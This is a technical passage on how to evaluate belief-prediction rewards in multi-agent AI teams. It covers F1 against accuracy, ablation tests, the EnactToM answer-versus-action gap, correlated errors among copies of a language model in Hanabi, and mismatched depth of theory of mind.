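The F1 score avoids this by ignoring the correct "open" answers. Precision is the share of the predicted "closed" entries that really are closed in the pedestrian's mind, and recall is the share of the real ones that the network finds. F1 combines them:

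$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 135 of 1,000 entries are "closed", and a predictor marks 200 entries as closed, 65 of them correctly.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "open" | 86.5% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Marks 200 entries, 65 correctly | 79.5% | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Always "closed" | 13.5% | 0.14 | 1 | 0.24 |

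Doering and colleagues' network also had an F1 of 0.39 on its test episodes. When they added training episodes with up to 12 closed places, F1 rose to 0.52, and they concluded that the score had been low largely because the network had too few false beliefs to learn from. But they also added such episodes to the test, which raised the share of "closed" entries to about 30 per cent. Always answering "closed" scores 0.46 on the new test, so the network's lead over that answer shrank from 0.15 to 0.06. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.300 to 0.462, but the score for random guessing rose by about the same amount, from 0.135 to 0.298. Testing both networks on the same episodes would show whether the extra examples helped.

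The belief-prediction reward has the same weakness as accuracy, because it averages the error over every belief on the list. If "open" is coded as 1 and "closed" as 0, and B knows only that 13.5 per cent of A's entries are "closed", B's best prediction is 0.865 for every place, with an expected squared error of 0.117. If 30 per cent of the entries were "closed", the best prediction would be 0.70 and the error 0.21. B would therefore receive a higher reward where false beliefs are rare, although it knows nothing about A in particular in either case. If B starts by predicting "open" everywhere, finding one false belief among 24 entries reduces the average error by only 0.04.

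Doering and colleagues compensate by giving "closed" entries five times as much weight in the loss. Using the same weights in a reward would give B a stronger reason to avoid agents who are mistaken, because each false belief it missed would lower its reward by five times as much. A designer could instead apply the weights only to the loss that trains the predictor.

For the 2023 agents, the equivalent of always answering "open" is to assume that every other agent shares their beliefs. A useful accuracy figure would cover only the cases where this assumption fails, and would use the same recorded episodes for every group of agents. An agent tested on its own episodes may have a low error because it has learned to stay in situations where everyone agrees.

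### From prediction to action

To find out whether an agent uses a prediction, Aru and colleagues recommend first looking for it in the network, for instance with a linear probe, and then removing the part that seems to contain it. If the agent plays as well as before, it did not need that part for the task.

Doering and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their pedestrian model. Removing the belief part changed the accuracy of its destination predictions by less than one percentage point, while removing the preferences lowered it substantially. When they edited the beliefs to mark the pedestrian's actual destination as "closed", its predicted probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Replacing the preferences shifted 13 to 34 points of probability towards places that matched the new preferences. A weak effect of beliefs is reasonable here, because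 pedestrians believe that most places are open. But the result shows that a network can have a separate, labelled set of beliefs and hardly depend on it.

Removing f would not show whether the 2023 agents act on the beliefs they predict, because their action layers do not use f. An experimenter would have to look in b and z for information about the other agents' beliefs, then disrupt that information.

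With language models, researchers can compare what an agent answers with what it does. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 household tasks for teams of mostly two or three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept a task only if agents could complete it when given all the private information, so that failures would come from coordination and not from handling objects. A run counts as a success if the objects end up in the required state. Afterwards, the researchers ask the agents questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

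The table gives percentages averaged over the seven models tested. The scores cover 40 tasks in each split, with three runs per task.

| | Standard split | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Belief questions, average run | 19.1 | 45.0 |
| Tasks, average run | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| Belief questions, right in all three runs | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Tasks, completed in all three runs | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The main published comparison is between 45.0 and 0.0 per cent, but the first figure is an average over single runs and the second requires three successes out of three. On the hard split, the gap is still large when both figures are calculated the same way, at 45.0 against 5.2 per cent averaged over single runs, or 16.4 against 0.0 per cent when all three runs must succeed. On the standard split there is almost no gap, and both Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions.

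How Juneja and colleagues built the hard split may explain part of the difference. A language model wrote the tasks from examples, and 90 per cent of the examples for the hard split were tasks that leading models had failed, compared with 80 per cent for the standard split. This favours tasks on which models act poorly, but not tasks on which they answer poorly. The experiment therefore shows that the two abilities can differ, but not that they usually do. The seven models tested, which include GPT-5.4 and o3, are also no longer the strongest available.

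In 37 of the 40 failures that the researchers examined, the agents failed to manage who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet was the right one but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object in the wrong cabinet. Rewarding that agent for correct answers about its partners' beliefs would not directly teach it to send the message earlier. It might help indirectly, as it did for Xiao and colleagues' defender, but that defender was instructed to use its guess.

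### What errors cost, and whether teammates share them

Using a prediction is not always a good idea. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, studied teams that act on guesses about their teammates' hidden rules, skill levels or conventions. They measured the benefit B on a scale where 0 is the score of a passive team that makes no use of such guesses and 1 is the score with perfectly correct ones. In the simplest case, a correct guess contributes 1, a wrong one contributes ℓ, and guesses are right with probability a:

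$$B = a + (1-a)\,\ell$$

Acting on the guesses is worthwhile if they are right more than a third of the time when ℓ is −0.5, or more than two thirds of the time when ℓ is −2. The accuracy an agent needs therefore depends on how harmful its mistakes are. In a version of Hanabi where players follow different hidden conventions for hints, the threshold rose from 62 per cent when the team had five lives to about 85 per cent when it had one.

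A team's results also depend on whether its agents make the same mistakes, which individual accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose two teammates each read a situation correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the team loses a card only if both are wrong. It loses the card 4 per cent of the time if their errors are independent and 20 per cent if they always err together. If one error is enough to lose the card, shared errors are better, because the team loses it 20 per cent of the time instead of 36 per cent with independent errors.

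Copies of the same language model share many of their errors. When they had evidence about a Hanabi teammate, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong about that teammate 32 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11 per cent of the time. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were all wrong 16 per cent of the time, compared with the 3.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 9 and 0.15 per cent. A designer who relied on accuracy would have deployed some Hanabi teams that did worse than the passive team.

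Accuracy can also be too strict a test of whether predictions are useful. In a task where a coordinator assigns jobs to workers with hidden rules, classifiers identified only 42 to 53 per cent of the rules, well below the threshold. Acting on their guesses still beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 conditions, because less than 0.4 per cent of their errors were harmful.

Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test they call the Blind-Spot Gate. They insert wrong beliefs into a simulated team, first one at a time and then in pairs, to measure what the errors cost. They combine these costs with the error rates of the predictor that they want to assess:

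$$\hat B = b_0 + \sum_u q_u c_u + \sum_{u<v}\left(q_u q_v + \lambda\Delta_{uv}\right) I_{uv}$$

Here b₀ is the benefit when every belief is right, q_u is how often belief u is wrong, and c_u is the change in benefit when only u is wrong. I_uv is the additional change when u and v are both wrong, and Δ_uv is how much more often both are wrong than they would be if errors were independent. The weight λ is normally 1. The team acts on its beliefs only if the estimate is positive.

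For example, suppose b₀ is 1 and there are two beliefs, each wrong 20 per cent of the time. Each wrong belief causes a loss of 0.5, and if both are wrong there is an additional loss of 5. If the errors are independent, the estimate is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the team should act. If the errors always coincide, the estimate is 1 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, so the team should not act.

The researchers tested the gate on 57 combinations of language-model team and game setting, using 20 random splits of the data. On average, an accuracy threshold approved 3.2 clearly harmful combinations per split, while the gate approved none. The gate also rejected slightly more beneficial combinations than the threshold did. In Hanabi, measuring how well the team played worked better than the gate once about 80 games were available. The gate also needs a simulator that accepts inserted beliefs, and it becomes unreliable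 when more than about four beliefs in an episode are wrong together. Of the 73 predictions the researchers registered before their tests, 48 held and 21 failed.

The belief-prediction reward penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether they are harmless or fatal and whether or not the agent's teammates have made the same mistake. The agents have to learn from the task reward which errors matter.

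### When deeper modelling does not help

Two agents can each reason sensibly about the other and still fail to coordinate. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which two agents repeatedly choose A or B and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. An agent of depth 0 expects its partner to repeat its last choice. An agent of depth 1 expects its partner to reason at depth 0, and so on. The "beliefs" in this experiment are predictions of the partner's next action.

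Suppose both agents have just chosen A. Two agents of depth 0 both switch to B, then both switch back. Two agents of depth 1 each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A. Neither pair scores anything in 15 rounds. If one agent has depth 0 and the other depth 1, only one switches, and the pair earns the maximum of 75. Pairs whose depths differed by one also did better in *Overcooked*, finishing in 44 to 51 steps on average, while other pairs took 84 to 100, with a limit of 100.

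Their solution is an agent that tracks which depth (0, 1 or 2) has best predicted its partner and responds to that depth's prediction. It scored at least 70 points with every partner of fixed depth, but two copies of the simplest version scored 0 because they kept adapting to each other in the same way. A version that chooses among the depths partly at random scored 68 with a copy of itself when both remembered only the last round. Depth also mattered less in a game with three choices, where more combinations succeed and the researchers made the agents' decisions more random.

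The 2023 agents predict beliefs about facts. A's belief about a door does not depend on what A thinks B will do, but what A does about the door may. B could therefore predict A's belief perfectly and still get in A's way.

Adding a module for reasoning about others does not always help a team of language models either. Mu and colleagues cite earlier work in which deeper theory of mind failed to improve such teams. Other researchers had blamed the models' limited ability or excessive reasoning, and Mu and colleagues add mismatched depth of theory of mind as a cause. In Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi experiments, one remedy was to act on fewer beliefs. Players withheld hints that depended on a teammate's convention until they had evidence about it. In all 30 conditions tested, this worked better than acting on every belief, and it always beat the passive team.

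In games where interests partly conflict, an agent may also see intentions that are not there. Alon (2026), in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, reports that excessive theory of mind leads to "paranoid-like overmentalisation". Alon still has agents model each other, but combines this with game-theoretic principles that deter more capable agents from deceiving. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, treat deciding whether to use theory of mind, and how deeply, as a separate step before reasoning about another's mind.

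A belief-prediction reward offers some protection against this during training. If B attributes a false belief to A when A has none, B's prediction error rises and its reward falls. After training, B no longer gets this correction, and an unfamiliar opponent may behave unlike any agent B has encountered.

### What a study should report

A study of belief-prediction rewards should report the following, for agents trained with and without the reward:

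- The error of the second-order beliefs where the other agent's belief differs from the predictor's own, and how often such cases occur. Two simple baselines belong beside it: copying one's own beliefs, and always predicting the average.
- F1 for false beliefs, when the beliefs are yes-or-no, with the cut-off that turns a probability into an answer.
- How an agent's actions change when the experimenter changes what another agent could see but leaves everyone in the same place.
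- Task scores when the policy receives the others' true beliefs, predicted beliefs or none. This requires a policy that takes such beliefs as input.
- The cost of individual wrong beliefs, and how often teammates are wrong together.
- All of these with unfamiliar partners as well, since agents may learn to predict only the partners they trained with.

The 2023 program already calculates the prediction errors for the reward, so they would cost almost nothing to collect.
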